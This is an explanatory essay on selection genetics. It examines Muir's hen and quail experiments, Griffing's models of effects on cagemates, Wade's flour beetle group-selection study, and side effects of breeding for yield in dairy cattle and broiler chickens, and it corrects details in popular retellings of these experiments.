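Later researchers did have a second selected line, but it doesn't support Wilson's story, in which the best individual in each group was bred. The National Agricultural Library's *Poultry Breeds* describes hens selected for low group productivity and survivability, as a contrast to hens selected for high values of both. The mechanism in Wilson's story is possible in principle, as the geneticist Bruce Griffing showed in the 1960s, and other experiments did select individuals within groups.

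Yudkowsky's 2007 post is more accurate than most of these versions. Its figures for survival (160 to 348 days), egg mass per hen (5.3 to 13.3 kilograms) and deaths in the three stocks match the 1998 review. He correctly identifies the group with 54 percent mortality as a control and the group with 89 percent as a commercial line, and he doesn't claim that Muir bred a line of bullies. Unlike GreyThumb, he is right that individual selection had raised egg production, since the commercial hens laid the most of the three stocks when housed alone.

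His wording misleads in smaller ways. All three stocks had intact beaks, but *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* mentions unclipped beaks only for the commercial line, so a reader could think the other hens had an advantage. Muir compared selected hens with unselected ones, and the commercial strain came from outside the experiment. The post makes this sound like a comparison of two selection methods by presenting group selection as the alternative to breeding from "the best individual hens".

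The larger problem is Yudkowsky's explanation of the bullying hens. He assumes that breeders counted each hen's eggs in a shared cage, and he treats individual cages as a remedy for violence that breeding had already caused. In Muir's account, breeders used individual cages to tell which hen had laid which egg, so they didn't see the violence while they were selecting.

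## Does breeding from the best individuals in a group increase aggression?

The Purdue experiment had no line bred from the best layer in each cage, so it could not show whether such breeding produces bullies. But Bruce Griffing had worked out in the 1960s when selecting individuals from groups should backfire, and other researchers have tried this kind of selection on hens and quail.

### Griffing's model

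The breeder's equation ignores the genes of a hen's companions. Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, let each animal's genes contribute to the performance of the whole group. In a group of n animals,

performance of one animal = its own direct effect + the indirect effects of its n − 1 companions

A hen's direct effect is her effect on her own egg count, through traits such as her appetite or her skill at dodging pecks. Her indirect effect is her effect on each cagemate's count, and it is negative if she pecks the other hens or blocks the feeder. Each effect has a genetic and a non-genetic part. The egg count a breeder records for a hen combines her direct effect with the indirect effects of her cagemates.

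Her genes affect the average of the flock through both routes, once through her own eggs and n − 1 times through her companions' eggs. Geneticists call the sum her total breeding value:

total breeding value = direct effect + (n − 1) × indirect effect

When the animals in a group are unrelated, the response of the average to individual selection is proportional to

V_D + (n − 1)C

Here V_D is the variance of the direct genetic effects, and C is their covariance with the indirect ones. C is negative if animals that do well tend to harm others. In groups of nine with V_D = 1 and C = −0.2, the result is 1 + 8 × (−0.2) = −0.6, so the average falls even though the breeder keeps the best performers. A hen whose direct effect is one unit above average lowers each companion's performance by 0.2 units on average, so the other eight lose 1.6 units in total while she gains 1.

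The average falls when C is below −0.125 in groups of nine, but only when C is below −1 in pairs. Large groups are therefore riskier if an animal affects every companion as strongly as it would in a small group. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, this is unlikely for most traits, and the effect on each companion probably weakens as the group grows.

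For group selection, the corresponding term is

V_D + 2(n − 1)C + (n − 1)²V_S

where V_S is the variance of the indirect genetic effects. If V_S is 0.1, this comes to 1 − 3.2 + 6.4 = 4.2. The term cannot be negative because it is the variance of the total breeding value, and a variance is an average of squares.

The responses to selection also depend on how much individual records and group averages vary, and these amounts differ, so −0.6 and 4.2 are not the sizes of the responses. If non-genetic differences add 2.2 to the variance of each animal's own performance and the selection intensity is 1, individual selection lowers average performance by 0.3 units per generation, and group selection raises it by about 0.55.

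A breeder can also keep selecting individuals but house them with relatives. If r is the relatedness between companions, the term for individual selection becomes r × 4.2 + (1 − r) × (−0.6) in this example. It is zero for first cousins (r = 0.125) and 0.6 for half-sisters (r = 0.25). A bully's sisters tend to be bullies too, so when she lives with them, their aggression lowers her own record.

Griffing (1968) showed in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II* that even group selection no longer guarantees that the average will not fall if farmers keep the animals in groups of a different size from the breeder's. With the values above, suppose a breeder selects the best pairs and farmers house the offspring in groups of twelve. The breeder has selected for the direct effect plus one indirect effect, but performance in the larger group depends on the direct effect plus eleven indirect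 effects. The term is 1 + 12 × (−0.2) + 11 × 0.1 = −0.3, so the average falls.

The model also covers hens tested alone. If the genes that raise laying also make hens more aggressive, C is negative even for these hens, and breeding from the best layers among them will make the flock more aggressive.

The model has no term for aggression, and C can be negative because of pecking, competition for food or shading among plants. J. van Rooijen objected that the method assumes feather pecking is aggressive. Bijma, Muir and Ellen (2014), in *Response to commentary on "Examples of overlooking common sense solutions"*, replied that it estimates the effects of both the pecker and the victim from the records of relatives, whatever causes the pecking. This makes the method useful to breeders, but it also means that a negative C or a falling average is not enough to show that the animals fight more.

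### Selection experiments in hens and quail

Lowry and Abplanalp, in papers published in 1970 and 1972, found that strains of hens selected in floor flocks dominated strains selected in single cages. This fits the idea that bullying benefits a hen only when she lives with others, but it doesn't show whether the floor strains had become more aggressive or the caged strains meeker. In 1975, J. V. Craig and colleagues reported that hens selected for early egg production under competition were more aggressive in adolescence. That is close to the popular story, although more aggression among young birds need not mean more deaths among adults in a laying house.

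The Purdue hens may be better evidence than the 1996 papers suggest. Muir and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the control and the commercial strain were samples of the same company line, taken 20 years apart, and that in between the company had selected hens on their production in single cages. If so, the difference between 54 and 89 percent mortality reflects that selection, and would suggest that laying and harmful behaviour are genetically linked. But the dates are hard to reconcile with this account, because the experiment began in 1982 and the comparison appeared in 1996. The original paper also describes the founding stock as a cross of several lines.

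Muir made a more direct test with Japanese quail, which mature in about six weeks and readily attack one another. Muir (2005), in *Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs*, adapted best linear unbiased prediction to separate an animal's direct effect from its effect on competitors. According to Flutre (2023), in a set of slides on the paper titled *Presentation of "Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding"*, Muir kept 16 birds in each 61-centimetre-square cage and gave them 240 grams of feed once a day in a trough 15.2 centimetres long. This was enough for all of them if they wasted none, but in some cages the dominant birds restricted the others' access.

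He selected two lines for weight at six weeks. In one he ranked birds by their estimated direct effects alone, the conventional method. In the other he ranked them by total breeding value, which adds 15 times the estimated indirect effect to the direct effect. *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups* (Griffing, 1969) had already shown that an index of this general kind gives the largest possible improvement and never a decline.

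Purdue University's *Happy and passive means more productive animals* (2005), a press release that reprints the abstract, gives the results over 23 hatches. The line selected on both effects gained 0.52 grams per hatch (± 0.25), or about 12 grams in total. The line selected on direct effects alone lost 0.10 grams per hatch (± 0.25), which could easily be chance. Percentage mortality rose in the direct-effects line, with a slope of 0.32 per hatch (± 0.15), and stayed roughly level in the other line, with a slope of −0.06 (± 0.15). According to the press release, productivity declined under classical methods, but the results in the abstract show only that it failed to improve.

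The rising mortality is the most direct evidence in these experiments that selecting individuals can make animals more harmful. Most deaths before weighing came from fighting, pecking or cannibalism, so mortality is a reasonable proxy for harmful behaviour. But Muir had only one line for each method, and the slope is about twice its margin of error.

*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* tested the effect of housing relatives together. Muir and two colleagues bred two lines of quail, using the same conventional ranking method and cages of 16 birds for both. In one line, they filled each cage with birds from a single sire family, all half-siblings or closer. In the other, they put no two birds from the same sire family in a cage. They recorded a weight of zero for any bird that died before weighing, so a family whose members killed each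 other scored badly.

The family line gained 1.30 grams per "mini generation" (± 0.31) and the random line gained 0.13 (± 0.40). Five mini generations, which came from overlapping hatches, make up one full generation, so the gains were about 6.5 and 0.65 grams per full generation. From the tenth mini generation on, 6.6 percent of the birds in family cages died from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5 percent in random cages. The researchers had not kept an unselected line, so they could not tell from these death rates whether selection had made the random line more violent than its ancestors.

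Housing relatives together also worked better than the more elaborate method of 2005, even though selection on both effects had always performed best in Muir's earlier simulations. Muir and colleagues suggest that the real version gained less than theory predicted because the estimates of the genetic variances and covariances contained errors. Selection also changes those quantities. The family method did not need separate estimates for direct and indirect effects, because the cage records already combined them.

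### How small effects add up

The quail estimates explain why the Purdue hens' response in the first generations was larger than the selection differential. In quail, the variance of the direct effects on weight was 24.6 and that of the indirect effects only 1.04. But each bird has 15 companions, so the indirect effects contribute 15² × 1.04 = 234 to the variance of the total breeding value. The covariance of −1.2 contributes 2 × 15 × (−1.2) = −36. The total is 24.6 − 36 + 234 = 222.6, which is larger than the variance in observed weight, about 165.

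This is possible because the effects of good and bad companions partly cancel out in a randomly filled cage. Together they add only 15 × 1.04 = 15.6 to the variance of a bird's weight. Selection changes the genes of all 15 companions in the same direction, so these effects don't cancel out. A trait can therefore respond much faster than its ordinary heritability suggests, if the breeder's method includes the effects on companions.

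The prediction for individual selection is uncertain. With the same figures, Griffing's term comes to 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6, which predicts a slight gain in weight. Muir's 2005 estimates, which had a much stronger negative correlation between direct and indirect effects (−0.56), predict a loss. The later paper reduced the correlation to about −0.24 to correct for a bias in the first model, which had not allowed for the non-genetic effects of cagemates on one another. The size of the correction came from a study of laying hens, on the assumption that quail were similar. The trends in both quail lines under individual selection were too close to zero to show which prediction was right.

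### Are the best animals usually bad companions?

*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* collects estimates for many species. The table below gives heritability from the ordinary model and total heritable variance, which includes effects on companions. Both are shares of the observed variance. A negative correlation means that genes raising an individual's own value tend to lower its companions' values.

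| Animals or plants | Trait | Heritability | Total heritable variance | Correlation of direct and indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens, crossbred | Survival time | 0.05–0.06 | 0.17–0.26 | −0.83 to −0.37 |
| Hens, purebred | Survival time | 0.07–0.10 | 0.15–0.19 | −0.31 to 0.18 |
| Quail | Body weight | 0.16 | 1.35 | −0.24 |
| Pigs | Growth in fattening | 0.13–0.24 | 0.23–0.59 | −0.02 to 0.24 |
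| Mink | Bite marks | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Eucalyptus | Trunk diameter | 0.34–0.42 | 0.05–0.08 | About −0.9 |
| Cattle | Social dominance | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.98 |

The correlation varies too much to support a general rule that the best individuals are bullies. Mink that bite the most also receive the most bites, so a breeder who chose the mink with the fewest bite marks would reduce biting, even without checking how much they bit others. Flutre, summarizing Muir's 2005 paper, writes that a positive correlation is hard to imagine for most traits. Mink are an exception, and the review also lists a correlation of 0.69 for the early growth of beef cattle in feedlots.

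For pigs, the estimates for growth are close to zero or slightly positive. Selecting the fastest growers should therefore still raise average growth, and a breeder who ignores indirect effects mainly misses some possible improvement.

Eucalyptus has the opposite problem, and it doesn't involve aggression. A large tree can take light and water from its neighbours, so the heritable differences in trunk diameter nearly vanish when the calculation includes each tree's effect on its neighbours. Planting only the offspring of the largest trees would do little to increase trunk diameter across the stand.

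Dominance is an extreme case because every contest has a winner and a loser. However long a breeder selects winners, the average animal will win half its fights. The animals could still become more aggressive, since each generation competes against the offspring of other winners, but a breeder who watched only the average win rate would not notice.

Among hens, the risk seems greatest in the crossbred birds that farmers keep. The review's predictions use the published estimates and a selection intensity of 1. Under these assumptions, choosing crossbred hens by their own survival in cages of unrelated birds would shorten average survival by 8.1 days per generation. Survival would not change in cages of half-sisters, and it would rise by 8.1 days in cages of full sisters. Group selection would add 10.5 to 24.1 days, depending on relatedness. In purebred hens, even individual selection among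 unrelated birds should add 9.7 days.

Breeding companies select mainly within purebred lines, and the results may not hold for the crosses they sell. In two crosses, a hen's genes affected her own survival in much the same way (the direct effects had a genetic correlation of almost 1), but their effects on her companions' survival differed (the indirect effects had a correlation of only 0.41).

Feeding can change the correlation between direct and indirect genetic effects within a single stock. Piles, David and colleagues (2017), in *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, studied 6,264 young rabbits from one line in cages of eight. They let some eat freely and gave the others 75 percent as much, as farms commonly do to protect rabbits against digestive disease. For growth, the correlation was about zero under free feeding and about −0.5 under restricted feeding,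 so on restricted feed, rabbits with genes for fast growth tended to slow their cagemates' growth. The correlation between total breeding values under the two regimes was only 0.26, and the researchers warn that selecting among freely fed rabbits might not improve growth under restricted feeding.

The rabbit results also help explain the quail results. Muir gave his quail one short feeder and one meal a day, so a dominant bird had much to gain. His experiment shows what individual selection can do when animals compete hard for food, but the effect could be much weaker when they do not.

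### Why indirect effects are hard to measure

Researchers must infer a hen's indirect effect from how her companions fare, and small changes in method can greatly change the estimate. Ellen, Ducrocq and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers*, analysed 16,780 purebred hens with intact beaks, kept four to a cage. Between 50 and 70 percent of the hens were still alive when the study ended, so the survivors' full lifespans were unknown.

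The researchers compared a simple model of days survived with a two-step method that accounts for these missing deaths. They estimated total heritable variance at 6 to 19 percent of the observed variance with the simple model, depending on the line, and at 32 to 64 percent with the two-step method. For one line, the estimate rose from 6 to 64 percent. With both methods, the correlation between direct and indirect effects was positive in two lines and negative in the third, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure of the sign in at least two of the lines.

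Breeders can sometimes manage without settling such disagreements, because an estimate can be good enough for choosing hens even if it poorly reflects the size of the indirect effects. When Ellen and colleagues hid some of the records and predicted them from the rest, the two methods did about equally well, and both predicted best when they included both direct and indirect effects.

Pens of full siblings work best for selection, but researchers cannot use them to estimate the variance of indirect effects, as the title of *Full sib pens of pigs are not suitable to identify variance component* indicates. Every animal in such a pen is equally related to all the others, so a family may perform well because of what its members do for themselves or what they do for one another. Groups made up of two families make it easier to separate these causes, but researchers need about 250 to 500 groups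 for a useful estimate. By 2014, nobody had managed to estimate indirect effects in broiler chickens or dairy cattle, which farmers usually keep in one large group.

### How breeders count effects on companions

One remedy is to select against the harmful behaviour directly. In one experiment, researchers counted how often hens pecked one another's feathers and bred from those that pecked least. Pecking fell significantly within three generations. But counting pecks takes too much time for a commercial breeding programme, and it doesn't measure the genetic differences that make some hens more likely to be pecked.

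A company can also keep its breeding candidates in single cages and judge them by relatives that live in groups. Ellen and colleagues tried this for six generations within a commercial layer programme, choosing candidates by how long their relatives with intact beaks survived in family cages. In the three generations where they bred for both long and short survival, average survival in the two lines differed by 26 to 29 days. The difference from unselected hens was less consistent, with hens in the long-survival line living 13 days longer in the first generation and 19 days longer in the sixth, but 12 days less in the fifth.

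Progress was slow because the company had to mate its candidates before many of their relatives had died, so it had little information to select on. Surroundings also affected survival, which differed by 20 percentage points between two locations housing birds of the same generation. Even so, hens from the long-survival line were less fearful and had fewer wounds on their combs and toes, which suggests less aggression and cannibalism.

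By 2014, companies that breed laying hens routinely judged cocks by small groups of their daughters housed together. Each cock's score therefore included the effects his daughters had on one another, although the companies' models had no separate term for these effects.

Pig breeders have more trouble, because farms often regroup pigs as they grow and do not always record which pigs lived together. Irene Camerlink and colleagues selected parents with good or bad estimated genetic effects on their penmates' growth, while keeping the effects on their own growth equal. After one generation, the two groups of offspring grew equally fast, though the researchers had taken steps to limit injuries, which may have hidden a difference. Offspring of the better parents did less harmful biting and damaged tails less, but they fought just as much when mixed with unfamiliar pigs. This suggests that selecting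 pigs for their effects on penmates may reduce harmful biting without reducing fighting.

*The Role of Genetic Selection on Agonistic Behavior and Welfare* (Brajon, Ahloy-Dallaire and colleagues, 2020) reports that pig companies still focused largely on individual production traits. The researchers compared 645 sows from two Canadian suppliers in groups of 46 to 91. One supplier removed the few sows that were hard to handle or caused serious distress to their penmates, while the other did not consider social behaviour. Sows from the first supplier still fought and bullied more in the days after being grouped together, but they lost fewer piglets. The lines differed in other ways and the researchers had no unselected sows for comparison, so the study cannot show whether selection for production had made either line more aggressive. It does suggest that breeders who remove a few troublesome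 animals still need to measure how the rest behave in a group.

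## What happened when flour beetles were selected for small populations?

The biologist Michael Wade ran the flour beetle experiment in Yudkowsky's other 2007 post to test whether selection between groups can change a trait at all, not as part of a breeding programme.

George Williams's 1966 criticism of Wynne-Edwards's theory of restrained breeding left open whether group selection could work under favourable conditions. Baer, Travis and Higgins (2000), in *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*, use a disease to illustrate the difficulty. A strain that multiplies faster than its rivals takes over inside its host, but dies out if it kills the host before the infection spreads. Selection between hosts then opposes selection within each host, and either can prevail.

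### Nine rounds of selection

Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, defined group selection as genetic change that results when some populations die out or multiply more than others. He kept separate populations of the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, and every 37 days, slightly longer than a beetle generation, he chose which ones would continue by their number of adults. In one treatment he favoured the populations with the most adults, and in another those with the fewest. He also kept a control series to measure the effect of individual selection, which happens within every population even when no one selects between them.

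*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014), a study of evolving computer programs, gives the sizes of the selected populations after nine rounds. The control figure comes from Wade.

| Treatment | Populations that Wade favoured | Average number of adults at the end |
|---|---|---|
| High | Those with the most adults | 178 |
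| Control | None | Near 50 |
| Low | Those with the fewest adults | 20 |

The control populations started with more than 200 adults and lost about three quarters of their number, although Wade did not select them for low numbers. Individual selection could have caused this decline by favouring cannibalism. Flour beetles eat the eggs and young of their own species. A beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs gets food and removes competitors of its own offspring, so the habit can spread even as the population shrinks. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* cites Wade's beetles as a real example of the result Griffing predicted, in which individual selection makes the whole group do worse. Inbreeding or a gradual change in laboratory conditions could also have reduced the control populations.

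If all the treatments started at about the same size, the low populations lost roughly 180 adults and the controls about 150, so most of the decline in the low populations would have happened without selection for small size. The high populations did not grow either, and selecting for large size only prevented most of the decline. Both treatments still had a large effect relative to the controls. The high populations ended with about three and a half times as many adults as the controls, and the low populations with two fifths as many.

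### How the low populations became small

The number of adults on the day of the count depends on how many eggs the females lay, how many of the young avoid being eaten, and how many survivors have finished developing. Roughly,

adults counted = eggs laid × share of young that survive × share that are adult by the count

Any of these factors can give a population a low score. Slow development is the oddest, because a population full of larvae and pupae can still have few adults.

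Wade measured nine traits in the selected populations, but at first the averages did not explain why the low populations had far fewer adults than the controls. The low populations matched or beat the controls on every trait that should contribute to population size. Their adults even ate eggs and larvae at a lower average rate than control adults did, and at about the same rate as adults in the high populations.

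The averages were misleading because the low populations differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Wade's explanation was that "there are many ways to achieve low population size".

An invented example shows how averages can hide this. Suppose that each of three populations has one factor at 0.2 times the control's level and the other two at 1.4 times, with a different low factor in each population. Every factor then averages (0.2 + 1.4 + 1.4)/3 = 1 across the three populations, the same as in the control. But each population has only 0.2 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 0.39 times as many adults as the control, or about 20 where the control has 50.

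The share of the decline that came from cannibalism differed from one population to the next, so no single percentage describes it. Later authors give cannibalism a larger role than the 1976 averages suggest. Goldsby and colleagues write that it was more common when Wade propagated small populations and less common when he propagated large ones. Baer and colleagues cite Wade's 1979 paper and a 1980 paper by David McCauley and Wade for the finding that cannibalism of eggs by larvae drove the evolution of population size in these beetles. Larvae eating eggs was the only trait in 1976 on which the high populations did no better than the controls.

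The controls are also an awkward standard for judging cannibalism, because their populations had shrunk so much. If the controls had become more cannibalistic over the nine rounds, the low populations could have eaten more of their young than their ancestors did without eating more than the controls did. In that case, much of the cannibalism would have come from ordinary selection between individuals, which Wade did not impose. The evidence supports cannibalism as an important cause of small populations, but not as the beetles' general response to selection for small populations.

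### Did the adults prefer female larvae?

The 1976 paper Yudkowsky cites does not support the words "especially female larvae" in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. It reports how much adults ate eggs and larvae, but not that they ate more females than males. Wade also recorded the sex ratio, which does not seem to have varied significantly between the low populations. It should have varied if the adults in some of them were eating mainly females. Baer and colleagues' description of the later beetle papers mentions larvae that eat eggs, but no preference for either sex.

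The detail is believable, since a population with few females lays few eggs in the next round. That may be why it entered the story, as a guess about the most efficient way to keep numbers down or as a misreading of the table. Without a source, it should be left out. Yudkowsky's claim that the adults turned to cannibalism also needs correcting, because only some of the low populations were more cannibalistic than the controls, and the later papers point to larvae rather than adults as the important cannibals.

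### Does the experiment support Yudkowsky's lesson?

Wade's experiment is a poor example of a breeder asking for one thing and getting another, because his selection criterion was the number of adults and he had no other goal the beetles could fail to meet. He wanted to know whether population size would respond to selection between populations, and it did. He later studied how the selected populations competed with a second species, *Tribolium confusum*, in *Group Selection, Population Growth Rate, and Competitive Ability in the Flour Beetles* (Wade, 1980).

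The failed expectation came from a theory about nature. Wade's experiment tests that theory only indirectly, because he selected for low numbers whether or not the beetles had food to spare. His results show which traits can make a laboratory population small, but not which traits would help a group of foxes survive a famine.

A weaker version of Yudkowsky's argument still holds: selecting organisms on a number alone does not determine how they will reach it. People who hoped that selection for small populations would produce gentle, restrained animals had not considered cannibalism, which it produced in some populations.

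Yudkowsky criticises the biologists for settling on one attractive outcome, but he makes the opposite mistake by settling on an ugly one. He writes that "of course" selection for small populations would favour animals that eat the young of others, not animals that restrain their own breeding. Some of Wade's low populations did lay fewer eggs. This need not be restraint in Wynne-Edwards's sense, because harmful genes or poor health can also reduce egg-laying. Still, a neutral forecaster would have listed lower fertility as a possible outcome, along with cannibalism and slow development.

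His post leaves out the populations selected for large size, which came closer to what the biologists had hoped for. In these populations, a beetle that ate its neighbours' young would have gained an advantage over them, but a population of such beetles would have been small, and Wade would have been less likely to propagate it. Adults in these populations ate fewer eggs and larvae than control adults did. So selection between groups restrained a selfish behaviour that selection between individuals favoured. Because that behaviour was cannibalism, however, restraining it produced larger populations instead of smaller ones.

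One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the low populations also support group selection. If small numbers keep a species from exhausting its food, the reader argued, it doesn't matter whether they result from cannibalism or from having fewer young. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky accepts some kind of group selection and rejects only the idea that it favours genes that harm their carriers for the good of the group. This second reader thought Wade's experiment had proved that idea wrong.

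The objection that Wade demonstrated group selection is correct, and the reply to it is too strong. Cannibalism probably does benefit the cannibal, but a beetle that lays fewer eggs or doesn't eat its neighbours' young is normally at a disadvantage within its own population. Both of these disadvantageous traits appeared in populations that Wade selected as groups. The experiment shows that group selection can favour such traits when a researcher imposes it strongly enough, but it provides no evidence that wild populations meet the same conditions.

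### How general is the result?

The beetles responded quickly, and so have other laboratory organisms. Prosocial World reports that Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments and found that selection between groups had an effect in every one, even where selection within groups opposed it. This may be partly because individuals affect their companions, which probably also sped up the response in Muir's hens. Baer and colleagues add that group selection can act on particular combinations of genes, on which individual selection has little effect.

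Their own experiment, published after that review, had a different result. They collected *Heterandria formosa*, a fish that grows to about three centimetres, from rivers in Florida and South Carolina. They kept eight lines of four tanks each, and selected four lines for large populations and four for small ones. Every six weeks they took the fish from the two fullest tanks in each high line and the two emptiest in each low line, mixed the fish within each line, and restocked all four of its tanks. After six rounds, the high lines averaged about 160 fish per tank and the low lines about 143. Chance could easily explain this difference, and the high and low lines had repeatedly swapped ranks during the experiment.

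The selection may have failed partly because Baer and colleagues mixed fish from different tanks. If a tank's population is small because of its particular combination of fish, mixing breaks up that combination. Baer and colleagues knew that mixing would weaken the response, but chose it because founding each new tank from a single old one would have caused more inbreeding. They suggest that selection by eliminating groups may work only when the groups are very small or exchange few migrants. Selecting for small populations thus changed beetle populations within nine rounds but had no detectable effect on the fish under a different procedure.

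### Muir's doctoral experiment

A beetle experiment that Yudkowsky doesn't mention may be a better example of his lesson. Before William Muir worked on hens, he studied *Tribolium castaneum* for his doctorate at Purdue under Earl Bell, who used the beetles because they are easy to rear and produce a new generation every month. In his 2016 interview with Prosocial World, Muir recalls selecting beetles that could survive in groups on very little food. He varied the number of beetles per group but kept the food per beetle the same, to find out whether group size affected the outcome.

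Muir says that group size mattered "profoundly", though it should have made no difference if each beetle had depended only on its own share. A beetle alone with a small ration can survive only by needing little food, but a beetle in a group of ten with ten rations can also take food from the others, or eat them. According to Muir, the selected beetles evolved to grow faster so that they could pupate first and eat the pupae of the slower ones.

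A breeder who selects for survival on little food presumably wants animals that need little food, but these beetles met the criterion by using their companions as extra food. This did not disappoint Muir, who had set out to study the effects of competition. The result led him to expect trouble in hens, but he found it hard to convince animal breeders that "bugs" were relevant to their work.

Muir gives no figures in the interview, and he was describing work he had done more than thirty years earlier. Other research on the same group of beetles also suggests that fast growth is not always an advantage. *Directional versus Stabilizing Selection for Developmental Time in Natural and Laboratory Populations* reports that in dense cultures of beetles of the same age, larvae eat the early pupae, which cannot move or defend themselves. Selection therefore works against fast development in these cultures.

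Both accounts can be true, since whether the fast beetles eat the slow ones or the reverse may depend on crowding, food supply and differences in age. Selecting for fast development succeeded in long-established laboratory populations but failed in strains recently taken from the wild. The study's explanation is that standard laboratory husbandry repeatedly creates dense cultures of a single age, which unintentionally favours an intermediate speed of development, while natural populations probably already experience selection for speed.

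## Why does breeding for one trait change others?

The hens, quail and beetles in these experiments harmed one another. Selection can also cause trouble within a single animal through correlated responses, as with the pig breeder who selects for growth and gets bad legs. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, drew on more than 100 publications about such changes in poultry, pigs and dairy cattle. They give this formula for the size of the response:

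CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_Y

X is the trait the breeder selects on, Y is the trait that changes with it, and CR is the change per generation in the average of Y. As before, i is the intensity of selection. The terms h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. The genetic correlation, r_G, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if genes that raise X tend to raise Y too, and negative if they tend to lower Y.

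Suppose a dairy breeder selects only for milk and keeps the best quarter of the animals, so that i is 1.27. Y is "days open", the time from calving to the next conception. Rauw and colleagues report heritabilities of 0.20 to 0.35 for milk yield, and genetic correlations of 0.37 to 0.68 between milk yield and days open in a cow's first lactation. With heritabilities of 0.3 for milk and 0.03 for days open, a correlation of 0.5 and an assumed standard deviation of 50 days,

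CR = 1.27 × 0.548 × 0.173 × 0.5 × 50 = 3.0 days

A farmer would hardly notice three more days per generation when cows differ by 50, but they would add up to a month over ten generations. The low heritability of fertility does little to prevent this. If the breeder ignored milk and selected each cow on her own days open, with the same intensity, the average would fall by only 1.9 days per generation, so selecting for milk would damage fertility faster than this direct selection could repair it.

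Farm records can hide the problem. The correlation a farmer observes between two traits has a genetic and an environmental part:

r_P = h_X · h_Y · r_G + e_X · e_Y · r_E

Here e² is 1 − h² for each trait, and r_E is the environmental correlation. Good feeding may help a cow give more milk and conceive sooner, which would make r_E negative for milk and days open. If r_E is −0.1, the observed correlation in the example is about −0.035. The best milkers would seem to conceive slightly sooner than other cows, but breeding from them would make the herd less fertile.

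### Where genetic correlations come from

Many genes affect several traits at once, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Genes for different traits can also be linked, meaning that they lie close together on a chromosome and offspring usually inherit them together. If a good variant for milk sits beside a bad one for fertility, selection for milk spreads both. Linked variants can separate when chromosomes exchange pieces, but this exchange cannot separate two effects of a single gene.

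A deeper explanation is that an animal's resources are limited, so it cannot use the same energy both to make milk and to fight an infection. Rauw and colleagues adopt a theory from Goddard and Beilharz in which an animal divides a fixed total of resources among different functions, and its fitness is the product of components such as the number of litters and their size. If an animal divides ten units equally between two components, the product is 5 × 5 = 25, but if it divides them eight to two, the product is 16. Natural selection therefore tends to favour intermediate values, and a breeder who increases one component takes resources from others. Rauw and colleagues expect traits outside the breeding goal to lose resources first.

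Dairy cows show how breeding for one trait might change others. In early lactation, a high-yielding cow uses more energy than she eats, so she draws on her body reserves. In one study, cows that gave more than 12,000 kilograms of milk lost 0.64 points on a five-point scale of fatness, compared with 0.38 points for cows that gave less than 6,000. Cows in another study first ovulated about ten days after their energy deficit peaked.

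If shortage is the cause, more feed should help, though *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* describes better feeding as a way to postpone the conflict until resources run short again. Consistent with this, studies with data from before 1970 found little or no link between a cow's milk yield and her fertility, while studies after 1975 more often found that high-yielding cows were less fertile. The timing is only suggestive, since dairy farming changed in many other ways over those years.

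### Dairy cattle

American Holsteins gave 79 percent more milk a year in 2004 than in 1964 (11,324 kilograms against 6,309) but took about 30 days longer to conceive. Farmers had changed feed and management over those 40 years as well as breeding. To separate the causes, Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues compared two lines that the University of Minnesota kept under the same conditions (*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, 2019). The line selected for milk since 1964 followed the national trends in yield and fertility, while the unselected line changed in neither.

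This is strong evidence that selection reduced fertility. The evidence available in 1998 was weaker. Of the four selection experiments that Rauw and colleagues list, two found that cows bred for milk took longer to conceive, and two found no significant difference in fertility.

Selection probably does not explain the whole national decline. The Holstein pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day cycle, fell by 9 points. Virginia Cooperative Extension (2005), a university advisory service for farmers, attributes 5 or 6 of those points to genetic change, and Virginia Cooperative Extension (2006) puts the genetic share at half. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* also lists changes in physiology and in feeding around calving as likely causes. The Minnesota herd shows what selection did under one farm's management,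 and commercial farms may have added other problems.

Ma and colleagues also looked for the genes involved by comparing 45,878 DNA markers in the unselected line and in modern Holsteins. They estimate that selection affected about 40 percent of the genome. The affected regions contained or lay near 198 genes with known roles in fertility. That count alone is weak evidence, because a search of so much of the genome will turn up many fertility genes anyway. There is stronger evidence in the regions with these genes, where variants that raised milk yield were more likely to lower the pregnancy rate than variants across the genome as a whole. The 40 percent estimate may be too high, because the researchers set their threshold for chance differences by comparing two groups of modern cows, which does not measure how far a small unselected herd could drift over several decades.

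Rauw and colleagues conclude that selection for milk generally raised the risk of udder infection, leg problems and ketosis, a disorder of energy metabolism, but lowered the risk of ovarian cysts and a displaced stomach.

### Meat chickens

Breeders of meat chickens (broilers) selected almost entirely for body weight at a given age, and the side effects were greater. Dutch broilers gained 21 grams a day in 1965 and 45 in 1996. Rauw and colleagues cite an estimate that genetic selection caused 85 to 90 percent of the increase in broiler weight, leaving the rest to better feed and management.

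Havenstein and colleagues compared a commercial chicken strain from 1991 with a randomly bred line dating from 1957. By 42 days, 9.7 percent of the modern birds had died, compared with 2.2 percent of the older type. After the third week, most deaths in the modern strain involved sudden death syndrome, leg problems or ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Tibial dyschondroplasia, a defect of the growing leg bone, affected 47.5 percent of the modern birds and 1.2 percent of the older type. The two stocks came from different populations, so some of the difference may have existed before selection.

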